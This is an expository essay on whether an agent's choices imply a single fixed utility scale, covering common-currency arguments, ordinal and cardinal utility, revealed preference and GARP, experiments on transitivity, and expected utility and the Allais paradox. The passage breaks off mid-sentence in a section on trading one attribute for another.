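# Does choosing one action imply a fixed utility scale?

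## What is being inferred when an agent picks one action?

A utility scale assigns a number to each thing an agent could choose, so that the agent always takes the available option with the highest number. Economists describe consumers with such scales, biologists describe foraging animals with them, and neuroscientists look for them in the firing of brain cells. A common argument that an agent has one starts from the fact that it can usually do only one thing at a time. In *Affording Affordances*, the philosopher David Spurrett (2018) gives the example of a creature that is hungry and thirsty at once, with food on one side, water on the other and a single mouth.

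Suppose a goat can choose hay or water, and it goes to the water. Hay and water do different things for a goat, so, according to one argument, it must have converted both into amounts of a single quantity, a *common currency*, and chosen the larger amount. It is easy to make the further assumption that this currency is permanent, so that the goat values everything it might ever want on one fixed scale.

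### How its proponents put the argument

*On the neural computation of utility* (Shizgal and Conover, 1996) gives a widely cited argument that choice requires a common scale. Shizgal and Conover studied rats choosing between sugar solution and electrical stimulation of the brain. For choice between such different goals to be orderly, they write, "the utility of all competing resources must be represented on a single, common dimension". They give the example of a shopper who sees potatoes priced in dollars at one grocer and in francs at another, and cannot tell which is the better deal until both prices are in one currency.

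The potato example makes the argument look easier than it is, because the potatoes are identical and dollars and francs already have an exchange rate. Shizgal and Conover next describe a shopper who has to pick between cheese and ham at the same price. They presume that she does it by computing the relative utility of each. The question is whether she needs a common scale to do that.

Other writers argue similarly. The physiologist Cabanac, in *Pleasure the common currency* (1992), holds that an organism must rank its priorities and "needs a common currency to achieve the ranking", which he takes to be pleasure. The psychiatrist George Ainslie, in *Picoeconomics* (1992), comes closest to arguing from the act alone. He reasons that an organism has limited means of expressing itself, perhaps a single channel of attention, so if something determines which behaviour it performs, "there must be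 a means of comparing them along a common dimension". The behavioural ecologists John McNamara and Alasdair Houston wrote in 1986 that anyone who explains behaviour by its evolutionary advantage "has to find a 'common currency' for comparing the costs and benefits" of different actions.

In *Philosophers should be interested in ‘common currency’ claims* (2014), Spurrett compares McNamara and Houston's sentence with Shizgal and Conover's and argues that they make different claims, despite their similarity. McNamara and Houston say that biologists who want to explain eating and drinking by their contribution to fitness (roughly, an animal's propensity to leave descendants) must express both in units of fitness, even if the animal has no internal currency. Shizgal and Conover are making a claim about what happens inside the rat. The internal currency can also diverge from fitness, as when people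 want sex with contraceptives or laboratory animals work for sweeteners that do not feed them.

The biologists' currency is also least well supported in cases like the goat's. Spurrett notes that behavioural ecologists have had the most success with narrow stand-ins for fitness, such as the net rate at which a foraging animal takes in energy. They have had much less success explaining how animals divide their efforts between very different goals, such as feeding, mating and avoiding predators.

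Spurrett turns Shizgal and Conover's sentence into a syllogism in *Shizgal and Conover’s ‘Orderly choice’ argument and evidence* (2013), a post on his research blog. Orderly choice is possible; orderly choice requires a representation of all the competing utilities on one dimension; therefore such a representation exists. The argument is valid, so the conclusion depends on whether orderly choice has that requirement and on what "orderly" means. Shizgal and Conover mean much more by the word than that the rat did one thing and not another. Over many trials, their rats weighed each reward against the size of the one they were giving up. A single choice, such as a goat going to the water once, does not show this.

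Shizgal and Conover also do not claim that the scale is fixed. They say the relative utility of two goods depends on the animal's bodily state and surroundings as well as on the amount of each good. Anyone who infers a permanent scale from one act is therefore drawing a stronger conclusion than theirs from less evidence.

### Seven claims from one trip to the water

It helps to spell out what someone would have to believe to infer from the goat's behaviour that it has a fixed utility scale.

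1. The goat took the water.
2. It ranked the water above the hay.
3. One ranking covers everything it could ever choose between.
4. Numbers can record that ranking.
5. The distances between the numbers mean something.
6. The same numbers hold in every bodily state and every decision.
7. The goat contains the numbers, and uses them to choose.

Each claim needs a premise that the one before it does not supply.

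A *menu* is the set of options open to an agent in one decision, here hay and water. The goat may have gone to the water because it found water better. It may also have been facing that way already, or have found the two equally good and gone to one of them anyway. Inferring a ranking from the act requires assuming that the act followed a comparison, and a single act is poor evidence for that. As a safeguard, Shizgal (1997), in *Neural basis of utility estimation*, defines the option with the higher utility as the one the animal chooses *consistently* in a given set of circumstances, and then only "at the time of decision". With a longer menu, a single choice leaves more of the ranking unknown. If the menu also includes a patch of shade, a trip to the water doesn't show how the goat would choose between hay and shade.

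Suppose, though, that the goat has chosen often enough to settle every comparison it has faced. Its *preference relation* is the set of all its pairwise comparisons, each of the form "at least as good as", such as "water is at least as good as hay" and "hay is at least as good as shade". If two options are each at least as good as the other, the goat is indifferent between them. These comparisons form a single ranking only if the relation is complete and transitive.

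*Completeness* means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A person who prefers tea to coffee still has incomplete preferences if, when comparing careers in law and music, they neither prefer one nor find them equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz similarly calls two values incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

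On his blog page *Philosophers should be interested in ‘common currency’ claims* (2013), Spurrett quotes Raz and also gives a more everyday example. Some number of milkshakes would probably get him to give up a piece of cake, but most people resent being asked how many they would take in exchange for one of their children. A parent who would turn down any number of milkshakes ranks the child above all of them, which is a definite comparison, so this is not a case of incomplete preferences. Preferences are incomplete only where the agent has no comparison to report.

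*Transitivity* means that if water is at least as good as hay, and hay is at least as good as shade, then water is at least as good as shade. With three options and no ties, there are eight ways to rank the options within the three pairs, and transitivity rules out the two that form a cycle (water over hay, hay over shade and shade over water, or the reverse). Most economists treat such cycles as a defect because a trader could exploit them with a *money pump*, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one but that leaves it worse off.

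Even a complete and transitive set of pairwise comparisons does not determine what the goat chooses from three or more options. Inferring that choice also requires assuming that adding shade as an option does not change how water compares with hay.

A complete and transitive ranking of a finite number of options can be represented by numbers. Each option's score is the number of options, itself included, that it is at least as good as. With water first, hay second and shade last, the scores are 3, 2 and 1, and a better option always has a higher score. When options vary continuously, such a representation may not exist. If any extra water, however little, outweighs any amount of hay, and hay matters only as a tie-breaker, the goat has what philosophers call a lexical ranking. This ranking is complete and transitive, but no assignment of one real number to each combination of water and hay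 can reproduce it.

The scores 3, 2 and 1 represent only the goat's ranking of water, hay and shade, and 100, 2 and 1 represent it equally well. The gap between water and hay is the same as the gap between hay and shade in the first set and 98 times as large in the second, but nothing in the ranking favours either set. This is *ordinal utility*, meaning that if the numbers *u* describe the agent, so do the numbers *f*(*u*) for any function *f* that keeps larger numbers larger.

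*Cardinal utility* is fixed except for the choice of zero and unit. If *u* is correct, the only other correct scales are of the form *au* + *b*, with *a* greater than zero. Temperature works like this. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, and it still does in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. What survives a change of scale is the ratio between two differences,

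(*u*(water) − *u*(hay)) / (*u*(hay) − *u*(shade)),

so on a cardinal scale one can ask how many times larger one gap is than the other. A bare ranking gives this ratio no value. To fix it, a theorist needs further evidence, such as how the goat chooses between gambles, and further assumptions about what those choices reveal.

An agent's utility scale may change within hours, even if the distances on it are meaningful. A goat that chooses water over hay may well prefer the hay once it has drunk its fill, without being irrational. The time at which it chooses can matter too, even if its bodily state stays the same. Spurrett (2014) discusses the finding of behavioural psychologists that animals and people value a reward roughly in inverse proportion to the delay before it comes. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 4 units or a reward of 6 that arrives two days later. Ten days before the smaller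 reward, they are worth 4/10 and 6/12, or 0.4 and 0.5, so the agent prefers the larger one. One day before the smaller reward, they are worth 4/1 and 6/3, or 4 and 2, so it prefers the smaller one. Its ranking of the two rewards reverses even though it follows the same formula throughout and its behaviour is predictable.

Anyone who wants the same numbers to hold throughout therefore needs a premise about stability. Thoma (2017) argues in *Advice for the Steady* that this premise is optional. In her view, the core requirements of orthodox decision theory can be justified as means to an agent's ends only to an agent that wants its dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across contexts. Some psychologists reject the universal scale altogether. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* proposes that people can compare options only with respect to a particular "covering value",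 which may reflect their goals, motivations or current state. On this view, a thirsty goat comparing hay and water would compare them as remedies for thirst, without needing an exchange rate that also applied to hunger.

### A pattern in behaviour, or a process behind it

The claim that the goat contains the numbers is about what goes on in the goat's head, while all the earlier claims could be true simply as descriptions of its choices. It is also partly independent of those claims. For example, Shizgal and Conover believe in a scale inside the rat without believing that the scale is fixed.

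Spurrett (2014) distinguishes two kinds of currency. An *ultimate* currency belongs to a theory of an agent's behaviour, and any single ranking that fits the agent's choices, even if only approximately, counts as one. A *proximal* currency helps produce the behaviour. The agent must have an organised set of internal states that carry information about values, and the processes that select its actions must use that information. Asserting an ultimate currency is a *pattern claim*, and asserting a proximal one is a *process claim*.

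A conventional chess program literally satisfies a process claim, since it generates possible positions, assigns each a value and picks its move by those values. At the other extreme, Spurrett points out in *Currencies can be 'ultimate' or 'proximal'* (2013) that some researchers ascribe ultimate currencies to plants, which have no cognitive states at all.

Microeconomists mostly make only pattern claims. In another post, *Ultimate currencies can be subjective or evolutionary* (2014), Spurrett quotes the philosopher and economist Don Ross on how Paul Samuelson redefined utility in 1938. On Samuelson's usage, an agent's utility is whatever its behaviour suggests that it consistently acts to make more probable. This is a respectable definition, but under it, "The goat drank because water had more utility" describes the drinking as part of a pattern in the goat's behaviour rather than giving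 its cause.

A process claim usually brings a pattern claim with it, because a scale that governs an agent's choices should show up in them. The reverse inference is much weaker, as Spurrett illustrates with the giant sea slug *Pleurobranchaea*. It eats almost any animal matter it runs into, including other sea slugs and their eggs, but it does not eat its own eggs while laying them. A biologist could accurately describe this behaviour with a ranking that puts intact eggs above a meal, and natural selection clearly favours the restraint. But the slug does not use such a ranking. During laying, its body releases a hormone that inhibits mouth movement, so it cannot eat anything.

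Spurrett points out in the 2018 paper that the mechanism also makes a laying slug miss any other food lying beside it. An animal that compared the value of each item could have eaten the food and spared the eggs. So behaviour can sometimes separate the two hypotheses, if one looks at the right set of options. Such behaviour does not refute the pattern claim, though, since a theorist can always add that a laying slug ranks fasting above everything else.

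The same slug chooses differently when it hunts. According to *A Core Circuit Module for Cost/Benefit Decision*, it weighs its need for food against the risk of an attack. A very hungry slug will attack even acidic seawater, while a sated one actively avoids food. *Implementing Goal-Directed Foraging Decisions of a Simpler Nervous System in Simulation* presents a computer model of these decisions, in which sensation, hunger and memory feed into a single "appetitive state" that switches the animal between approach and avoidance. This state looks much like a small common currency, but not a fixed one. According to *A common modular design of nervous systems originating in soft-bodied invertebrates*, the slug's threshold for feeding can vary a million-fold between ravenous hunger and satiety. This fairly simple animal therefore appears to use something like a scale for one kind of decision and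 a plain override for another.

Spurrett criticized the general argument earlier, in *Need there be a common currency for decision-making?* (2009). There he examined the view that options must have values on a common scale to compete at all, and for comparison to end in a choice. He reconstructs the main argument for this view, tests it against empirical and theoretical considerations, and concludes that in a strong form it "does not survive the criticism". He thinks this failure should make us reconsider the sense in which complex living things, including people, are straightforwardly agents.

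The 2018 paper leaves open whether orderly choice *must* involve a common currency. It argues only that representing value internally is a good way for an animal to choose efficiently, and that neuroscientists have found evidence of a common scale in the brain for a wide range of choices. On his blog, he doubts that there is any general argument for a common currency, but still thinks that humans approximately have one some of the time, as a contingent fact.

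## When do many choices fit one ranking?

When the goat takes water from a menu of water, hay and shade, its choice fits two of the six strict rankings (rankings without ties). The number of rankings that fit grows quickly as the menu gets longer. An agent that takes one option out of ten could have any of 362,880 strict rankings.

Anyone who wants the whole ranking needs the agent's choices from other menus too, and those choices have to be consistent with one another.

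### Choices from every menu

A *choice function* is a rule that gives, for each menu, the option the agent would take, or several options if the agent would be content with any of them. Most of a choice function is hypothetical, because the goat faces one menu at a time and the function also covers what the goat would choose from all the others.

The economist Amartya Sen formulated two consistency conditions for choice functions. *Contraction*, or alpha, requires that if an agent would take an option from a menu, it would still take that option after other options are removed. A goat that takes water from water, hay and shade must still take water when the shade is gone. *Expansion*, or beta, concerns ties. If an agent would take either of two options from a menu, then after more options are added, it must still be willing to take either one or refuse both. A goat that is equally happy with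 hay or straw can't accept hay but refuse straw once someone adds oats.

Kenneth Arrow and Sen showed that, for a choice function covering every finite menu, contraction and expansion both hold if and only if one complete, transitive ranking explains all the choices. An agent who always takes the top-ranked options clearly satisfies both conditions. To prove the converse, call *x* at least as good as *y* if the agent would take *x* from the menu {*x*, *y*}. This relation is complete because the agent takes something from every pair. To show that it is transitive, suppose that *x* is at least as good as *y*, that *y* is at least as good as *z*, and that the agent is offered all three.

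- If it would take *z*, then by contraction it would take *z* from {*y*, *z*}. It would also take *y* from that pair, so by expansion it would take *y* from the three.
- If it would take *y*, the same reasoning applied to {*x*, *y*} shows that it would take *x* from the three.
- So it would take *x* from the three in every case, and by contraction it would take *x* from {*x*, *z*}. That makes *x* at least as good as *z*.

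Completeness requires little of the agent here, because the proof defines whatever the agent takes from a pair as at least as good as the other option, even if the agent had no view and picked arbitrarily.

Without expansion, choices can fit a preference relation that is not a ranking. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) cites Sen's result that a choice function fits some preference relation exactly when it satisfies contraction and a weaker condition, gamma. Gamma requires that an option the agent would take from each of two menus is also one it would take from the two combined. Suppose someone dislikes sugar in coffee but cannot taste a difference of half a spoon. They are indifferent between no sugar and half a spoon, and between half a spoon and a whole one, but they prefer no sugar to a whole spoon. Offered all three cups, they would take either the unsweetened cup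 or the half-spoon cup. These choices satisfy contraction and gamma, but no ranking can reproduce them because expansion fails: the half-spoon and whole-spoon cups tie when only those two are offered, but adding the unsweetened cup rules out only the whole-spoon cup.

If an agent always takes exactly one option, expansion never applies, and we can see how demanding contraction is by counting the choice functions that satisfy it. With three options there are three pairs, each with two possible choices, and one menu of three, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible choice functions. Only 6 fit a ranking. Of the other 18, 6 contain a cycle among the pairs. In the remaining 12, the choices from pairs fit a ranking, but the agent doesn't take its top option when all three are available, as if the third option had changed how the others compared.

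With three options, an agent that chose at random would fit some ranking one time in four. With four options, there are 20,736 choice functions and 24 rankings, so the chance falls to one in 864. With five, there are about 310 billion choice functions and 120 rankings. A perfect fit with three options is therefore weak evidence that the agent has a ranking, but a perfect fit across every menu drawn from five options would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

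### What purchases reveal

Nobody observes an agent's choice from every menu. Samuelson's theory of *revealed preference*, which he began in 1938, uses the prices and purchases that economists do observe. A shopper's menu is every basket of goods she can afford. If she buys one basket when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she finds the one she bought at least as good.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, sets out the modern form of the test. Let *x*ₜ be the basket she buys on occasion *t* and *p*ₜ the prices she faces, so that *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ is what she spends. The basket *x*ₜ is directly revealed preferred to *x*ₛ if

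*p*ₜ·*x*ₛ ≤ *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ,

and it is revealed preferred to *x*ₛ if a chain of such comparisons leads from one to the other. The *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference*, or GARP, requires that whenever *x*ₜ is revealed preferred to *x*ₛ, *x*ₜ did not cost strictly less than *x*ₛ on the day she bought *x*ₛ. If it had, she would have passed over a basket at least as good and paid more.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function makes every purchase the best one she could afford. ("Concave" means roughly that extra amounts never add more than earlier ones did.) His proof also gives a way to check. One looks for a number *u*ₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase such that

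*u*ₛ − *u*ₜ ≤ λₜ *p*ₜ·(*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ)

for every pair of purchases. Here *u*ₜ is the utility of the basket and λₜ is roughly what one more unit of money would have been worth to her. These are linear inequalities, so a computer can solve them quickly.

Someone who is indifferent between all baskets could buy anything, so without the word "increasing", a utility function that gives every basket the same number would fit any data. Data can fail the test only if we assume that some small change to the shopper's basket could always make her better off. Under that assumption, also requiring continuity and concavity rules out no more data, because if any utility function fits a finite list of purchases, a continuous, increasing and concave one does too.

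Suppose a shopper buys one apple and two pears when apples cost 1 and pears cost 2. The next week the prices swap, and she buys two apples and one pear.

| Prices (apple, pear) | Cost of 1 apple, 2 pears | Cost of 2 apples, 1 pear | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 5 | 4 | 1 apple, 2 pears |
| (2, 1) | 4 | 5 | 2 apples, 1 pear |

In the first week she could have bought two apples and a pear for 4 and spent the remaining 1 on more fruit. If more fruit is better, the one apple and two pears she chose must have the higher utility. By the same reasoning, her choice in the second week means that two apples and a pear must have the higher utility. No utility function that increases with the amount of fruit can fit both choices.

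To measure how badly a set of purchases fails to fit one ranking, economists often use Afriat's *efficiency index*. They multiply every budget by a factor *e* before comparing baskets, and the index is the largest *e* at which the contradictions disappear. The shopper spent 5 each week and the rejected basket cost 4, so the contradiction disappears when 5*e* is at most 4, which makes her index 0.8. Andrews notes that the economist Federico Echenique has criticised common interpretations of the index, so 0.8 may not mean that she wasted a fifth of her money.

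The index can also fail to detect a contradiction. If both fruits had cost 1 in the first week, so that either basket cost 3, and everything else had stayed the same, her purchases would still violate GARP. But even the smallest cut to the first budget would put the rejected basket out of reach, so her index would be 1, the same as a perfectly consistent shopper's. Alternative measures, which estimate how much money a trader could in principle extract from her, are positive exactly when GARP fails, but they can jump when a purchase changes only slightly.

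A shopper may fail the test because she stopped liking pears between the two weeks. GARP assumes that all her purchases come from the same ranking, so a violation could mean that she has no ranking or that her ranking changed. Passing can be weak evidence that she has one ranking. If prices stay the same and she spends all of a budget that grows each week, she can't violate GARP, because she could never have afforded a later basket in an earlier week. The test is demanding only when budgets cross, meaning that each includes baskets that another excludes.

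People's choices in budget experiments do not fit one ranking perfectly. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues gave the language model GPT-3.5 budget problems about risk, time, social preferences and food. The model's average consistency index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than that of human subjects in comparable experiments.

### Turning a ranking into numbers

In a finite set, each option can be scored by the number of options it is at least as good as. In an infinite list, those counts may all be infinite, but weights can replace them. The first option on the list gets a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on, and each option's score is the total weight of the options it is at least as good as. No score exceeds 1, and a better option always scores higher, because its total includes all the weights in the worse option's total plus its own. So any complete, transitive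 ranking of a *countable* set (one whose members can be put in a list) has a utility function.

Baskets that vary continuously cannot be put in a list. Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that a complete, transitive ranking of such baskets has a continuous utility function if the ranking is continuous. A ranking is continuous if, whenever A is better than B, anything close enough to A is also better than B, and A is better than anything close enough to B.

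When more of each good is always better, one can build the utility function directly. The utility of a basket is the amount *t* for which a second basket, containing *t* units of every good, is exactly as good as the first. As *t* rises, the second basket goes from worse than the first to better, and continuity guarantees that the two are equally good at some point.

This construction fails for the lexicographic goat, which cares about hay only when the amounts of water are equal. For this goat, no basket with *t* units of each is exactly as good as a basket of 5 units of water and 1 of hay. The basket with *t* units of each is worse when *t* is below 5, because it has less water. It is better at *t* = 5, because it has the same water and more hay, and also above 5, because it has more water.

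No function can represent the goat's ranking. Suppose some function *u* did. For each amount of water *w*, the goat prefers *w* with one unit of hay to *w* with none, so there is a gap between *u*(*w*, 0) and *u*(*w*, 1). Every such gap contains a fraction. The gaps for different amounts of water never overlap, because any extra water outweighs the hay, so each amount of water would have a different fraction in its gap. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so *u* cannot exist.

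This obstacle has no practical effect on measurement. Weighing water and hay in whole grams makes the combinations countable, and the utility function *w* + *h*/(*h* + 1), where *w* is grams of water and *h* is grams of hay, represents the goat's lexicographic ranking exactly. Six grams of water with no hay scores 6, while five grams of water with any amount of hay scores below 6.

All these numbers are still only ordinal, and purchases don't fully determine even the order. The shopper's first basket, one apple and two pears, is the best she can afford if her utility is the smaller of 2*a* and *p*, where *a* is the number of apples and *p* the number of pears, but also if her utility is *a* × *p*⁴. The first function ranks one apple with 1.2 pears above four apples with one pear, and the second ranks them the other way round. So if a list of purchases passes Afriat's test, at least one ranking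 fits it, and usually many do.

### Do people's choices fit a ranking?

The best-known evidence that a person's choices sometimes don't fit one ranking comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), he was trying to produce intransitive choices, not to measure how common they are. He used five gambles, *a* to *e*, in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. His subjects saw the chance only as the black part of a disc, which made a difference of 1/24 easy to ignore. Tversky expected some of them to choose the larger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the series, and the better chance when the gambles were far apart. Anyone who does this must violate transitivity somewhere.

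Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the 8 who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between the gambles in every pair 20 times. One subject took *a* over *b* 15 times out of 20, *b* over *c* 17 times, *c* over *d* 16 times and *d* over *e* 17 times, but took *a* over *e* only 3 times. Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the subject took it more than half the time. By that definition, six of the eight violated transitivity, and by his test the violations were significant for five of them. When he explained transitivity to his subjects, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

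His statistics were wrong, though. Iverson and Falmagne corrected the test in 1985 and found only one significant violation.

A deeper problem with counting majorities is that majority choices can form a cycle even when the person has a transitive ranking every time she chooses. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) describe a professor who always picks the closest meeting place. She teaches in three buildings, from which her rankings of the places are *ABC*, *BCA* and *CAB*. Over a term, she picks *A* over *B* two-thirds of the time, and likewise *B* over *C* and *C* over *A*.

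Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested something else. Suppose a person has some strict ranking at each choice, though perhaps a different one each time. Whenever *x* is above *y* and *y* is above *z*, *x* must be above *z*. It follows that the probabilities of choosing each option over another satisfy

*P*(*x* over *y*) + *P*(*y* over *z*) − *P*(*x* over *z*) ≤ 1.

The professor just passes, with 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chooses *x* over *y* 90% of the time, *y* over *z* 90% of the time, and *x* over *z* only 70% of the time fails, with 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, even though their majority choices follow the ranking *x*, *y*, *z*.

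Six of Tversky's eight subjects broke this limit somewhere, but only one did so by more than chance could explain. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students at the University of Illinois. They used three sets of gambles: Tversky's at 2007 prices, cash gambles with equal average payoffs, and gambles for prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Each student again chose 20 times within every pair. Of the 54 resulting sets of choices, two violated the limit significantly, both from the same student. Chance alone would produce about that many at the 5% level. The test was reasonably sensitive, detecting 76.6% of 1,000 randomly chosen patterns outside the limit in simulations. Their reanalysis of an older bird experiment by Waite was less favourable to transitivity, with significant violations in 4 of 12 birds.

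I think this is good evidence that most of the students had a transitive ranking when they chose, but much weaker evidence that they had *one* ranking.

Regenwetter and colleagues' model lets a person hold a different ranking at every choice. Someone with a single strict ranking who made no errors would choose the same gamble from a pair all 20 times, and Tversky's subject did not. Regenwetter and colleagues find it unsatisfying to explain the minority choices as errors, because people often choose each of two options close to half the time, which would imply error rates near 50%. The students also had to pick one gamble from each pair and could not report indifference or a lack of preference. The experiment therefore imposed completeness on their answers, much as the definition of a choice function does.

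Researchers still disagree about how often transitivity fails. *Risky decision making* describes later experiments as failing to reproduce Tversky's pattern. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reach a different conclusion in *Violations of transitive preference*, using Tversky's data and four replications. Together these covered 116 people, 26 of whom had no usable data. They fitted models in which a person weighs the difference in odds against the difference in prizes, instead of valuing each gamble separately. Models that predict majority cycles had strong statistical support for 35% of the 116 people.

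Some of those people could have a ranking that changes, like the professor. A changing ranking cannot explain choices that break the limit Regenwetter and colleagues tested, and models that break it had strong support for 27 people, or 23%. Seven of the 27 were subjects whom Tversky or Montgomery had selected for showing signs of intransitivity. But 19 were among the 59 participants in two experiments with unselected subjects. Only one came from the Illinois experiment.

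In four of the experiments, Ranyard and colleagues could also predict fairly well from a person's other choices whether they would show majority cycles. The models that predict cycles had strong support for 20 of the 29 people expected to show them, and for 5 of the 31 others. Random errors do not easily explain this difference. So for a minority of people, it seems that no ranking fits their choices among these gambles, even one that changes from trial to trial. Tversky designed the gambles to produce such cycles, so the share of people who show them here is a poor guide to how common they are in ordinary decisions.

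## What gives the distances on a utility scale a meaning?

Suppose one ranking fits everything a goat chooses, with water first, hay second and shade last. The scores (3, 2, 1) and (100, 2, 1) both match that ranking, although they put hay at very different distances from water. No choice among the three can show which set is right, because on every menu the same option has the highest score in both. Adding oats would not help, because if the goat ranks oats between water and hay, any score between those of water and hay will fit.

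A ranking settles some comparisons of distance. The gap between water and shade contains the gap between water and hay, so it is larger on any scale that fits the ranking. But the ranking doesn't determine how the gap between water and hay compares with the gap between hay and shade, because neither contains the other.

Comparing those two gaps requires another kind of evidence. The philosopher Jean Baccelli lists the usual sources: choices that involve risk, choices over time, and other cases where an option's worth is a sum of separate parts. Some psychologists and economists have also used how often an agent picks one option over another when repeatedly offered the same two options.

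### Lotteries

A *lottery* gives each of several outcomes with a stated probability. Suppose the goat must choose between hay and a lever that gives water 10% of the time and shade otherwise. Suppose also that a lottery is worth its *expected utility*, the average of its outcomes' scores weighted by their probabilities. On the scale (3, 2, 1), the lever is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, which is less than the 2 for hay. On the scale (100, 2, 1), the lever is worth 10.9, which is more than the 2 for hay, so the two scales now predict different choices.

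The *standard gamble* uses this to find where hay belongs. Call water *a*, hay *b* and shade *c*, and set *u*(*a*) = 1 and *u*(*c*) = 0, which only chooses a zero and a unit. Then vary the lever's chance of water until the goat finds the lever exactly as good as the hay. If that happens at probability *p*,

*u*(*b*) = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

If *p* is 0.6, hay is 60% of the way from shade to water. The scale (3, 2, 1) would require *p* to be 0.5, and (100, 2, 1) would require it to be 1/99, or about 1%.

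All this assumes that the goat values lotteries by their expected utility. In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a proof of the conditions under which an agent does so. In the usual modern version, the agent's preferences over lotteries must be complete and transitive, and must meet two further conditions on lotteries L, M and N.

1. *Continuity*: if L is better than M and M is better than N, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good as M.
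2. *Independence*: L is at least as good as M if and only if a chance *p* of L, and otherwise N, is at least as good as the same chance of M, and otherwise N. This must hold for every N and every *p* above zero.

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some function *u* on the outcomes represents them, meaning that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected *u* is at least as high.

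A parent who would not give up a child for any number of milkshakes can still satisfy continuity. Continuity requires only that some risk to the child, perhaps a tiny one, be worth taking for a milkshake, and parents take such risks when they drive their children to a café.

The proof is mostly the standard gamble repeated. Continuity implies that every outcome is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the outcome's utility is the chance of the best one in that gamble. Independence implies that we can replace each outcome in a lottery with its gamble without making the lottery better or worse, which leaves only the best and worst outcomes. For example, a lottery that gives hay half the time and shade otherwise becomes a 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% chance of water and otherwise shade. The lottery's expected utility is also 0.3. Independence also implies that a higher chance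 of the best outcome is always better, so the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility.

The same reasoning shows that two scales that both work can differ only in their zero and unit. Multiplying every utility by a positive number and adding a constant changes no comparison between averages, so if another scale *v* also works, we can choose its zero and unit so that *v*(*a*) = 1 and *v*(*c*) = 0. Hay is still exactly as good as a chance *p* of water, so *v*(*b*) must again be *p*.

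Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, call these numbers only *relatively* cardinal, because they are unique only if a lottery's score has to be the average of its outcomes' scores. If we square the goat's expected utility for every lottery, the lotteries stay in the same order, but hay gets 0.36 instead of 0.6. A lottery's score is then no longer an average, which makes the squares inconvenient, but they describe the goat's preferences just as accurately.

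The method also assumes that the agent believes the probabilities. Baccelli and Mongin describe how the philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel handled this in the 1950s. They needed an event that each subject would treat as a fair coin toss, meaning that the subject would not mind swapping the prizes for the event happening and not happening. Subjects seemed to prefer betting on heads or on tails with actual coins, and they had similar preferences between odd and even numbers on a die. The experimenters therefore used a die with the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ on its faces, and stakes of a few cents. Their data still did not settle whether the subjects maximised expected utility.

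### The Allais choices

Independence is the condition that people most famously break. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that show how. In a common version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prizes are in millions of dollars.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
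| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain, and D to C, because a 10% chance of five million seems better than an 11% chance of one million. Each preference is easy to understand, but no expected-utility scale fits both. Let the utility of nothing be 0, that of five million be 1, and that of one million be *x*. Preferring A to B requires

*x* > 0.10 + 0.89*x*,

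so *x* must be more than 10/11. Preferring D to C requires 0.10 > 0.11*x*, so *x* must be less than 10/11.

Someone can make these choices and still have a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries. Suppose she scores each one by ½*q*² + ½*r*², where *q* is her chance of winning at least one million and *r* is her chance of winning five million. Then A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.495, while C scores 0.006 and D scores 0.010. She always prefers a better chance of a better prize, and her preferences are continuous. Her scores give her an ordinal utility function over lotteries, but there is no utility scale for the prizes whose probability-weighted averages predict her choices.

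The standard gamble would not reveal this on its own. Her rule gives a chance *p* of five million, and otherwise nothing, a score of *p*², so she finds it as good as a certain million when *p* is about 0.71. An experimenter would record 0.71 as her utility for a million, calculate the expected utility of B as 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.71 = 0.73, and predict that she would choose B over A, but she chooses A. The standard gamble yields a number for almost anyone, so further choices are needed to show whether that number belongs to a scale.

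Defenders of independence point to the last column of the table. On tickets 12 to 100, A and B pay the same, and so do C and D. On tickets 1 to 11, A is identical to C and B to D. Someone who prefers A to B therefore seems to have no reason to switch to D when the prize on tickets 12 to 100 changes. A natural reply is that this prize makes the million certain in A, and a person may reasonably care about certainty. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million may also feel worse than winning nothing in a lottery where that was always likely. If so, the table lists two different outcomes as one, and separating them removes the contradiction. But if a theorist may divide outcomes like this whenever a choice doesn't fit, no choice can count as evidence against the scale.

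Theorists still disagree about whether a rational agent must maximise expected utility. Mongin and Baccelli describe repeated reassessments of the theory, some favourable, some dismissive, and some accepting it with qualifications.

### Trading one attribute for another

Lotteries are not the only way to compare gaps. Consider someone looking for a job who cares about her monthly pay and the length of her commute. She finds 2,000 dollars with a 45-minute commute exactly as good as 2,200 with a 60-minute one. She also finds 2,200 with 45 minutes exactly as good as 2,500 with 60. If the worth of a job is *f*(pay) + *g*(commute), then

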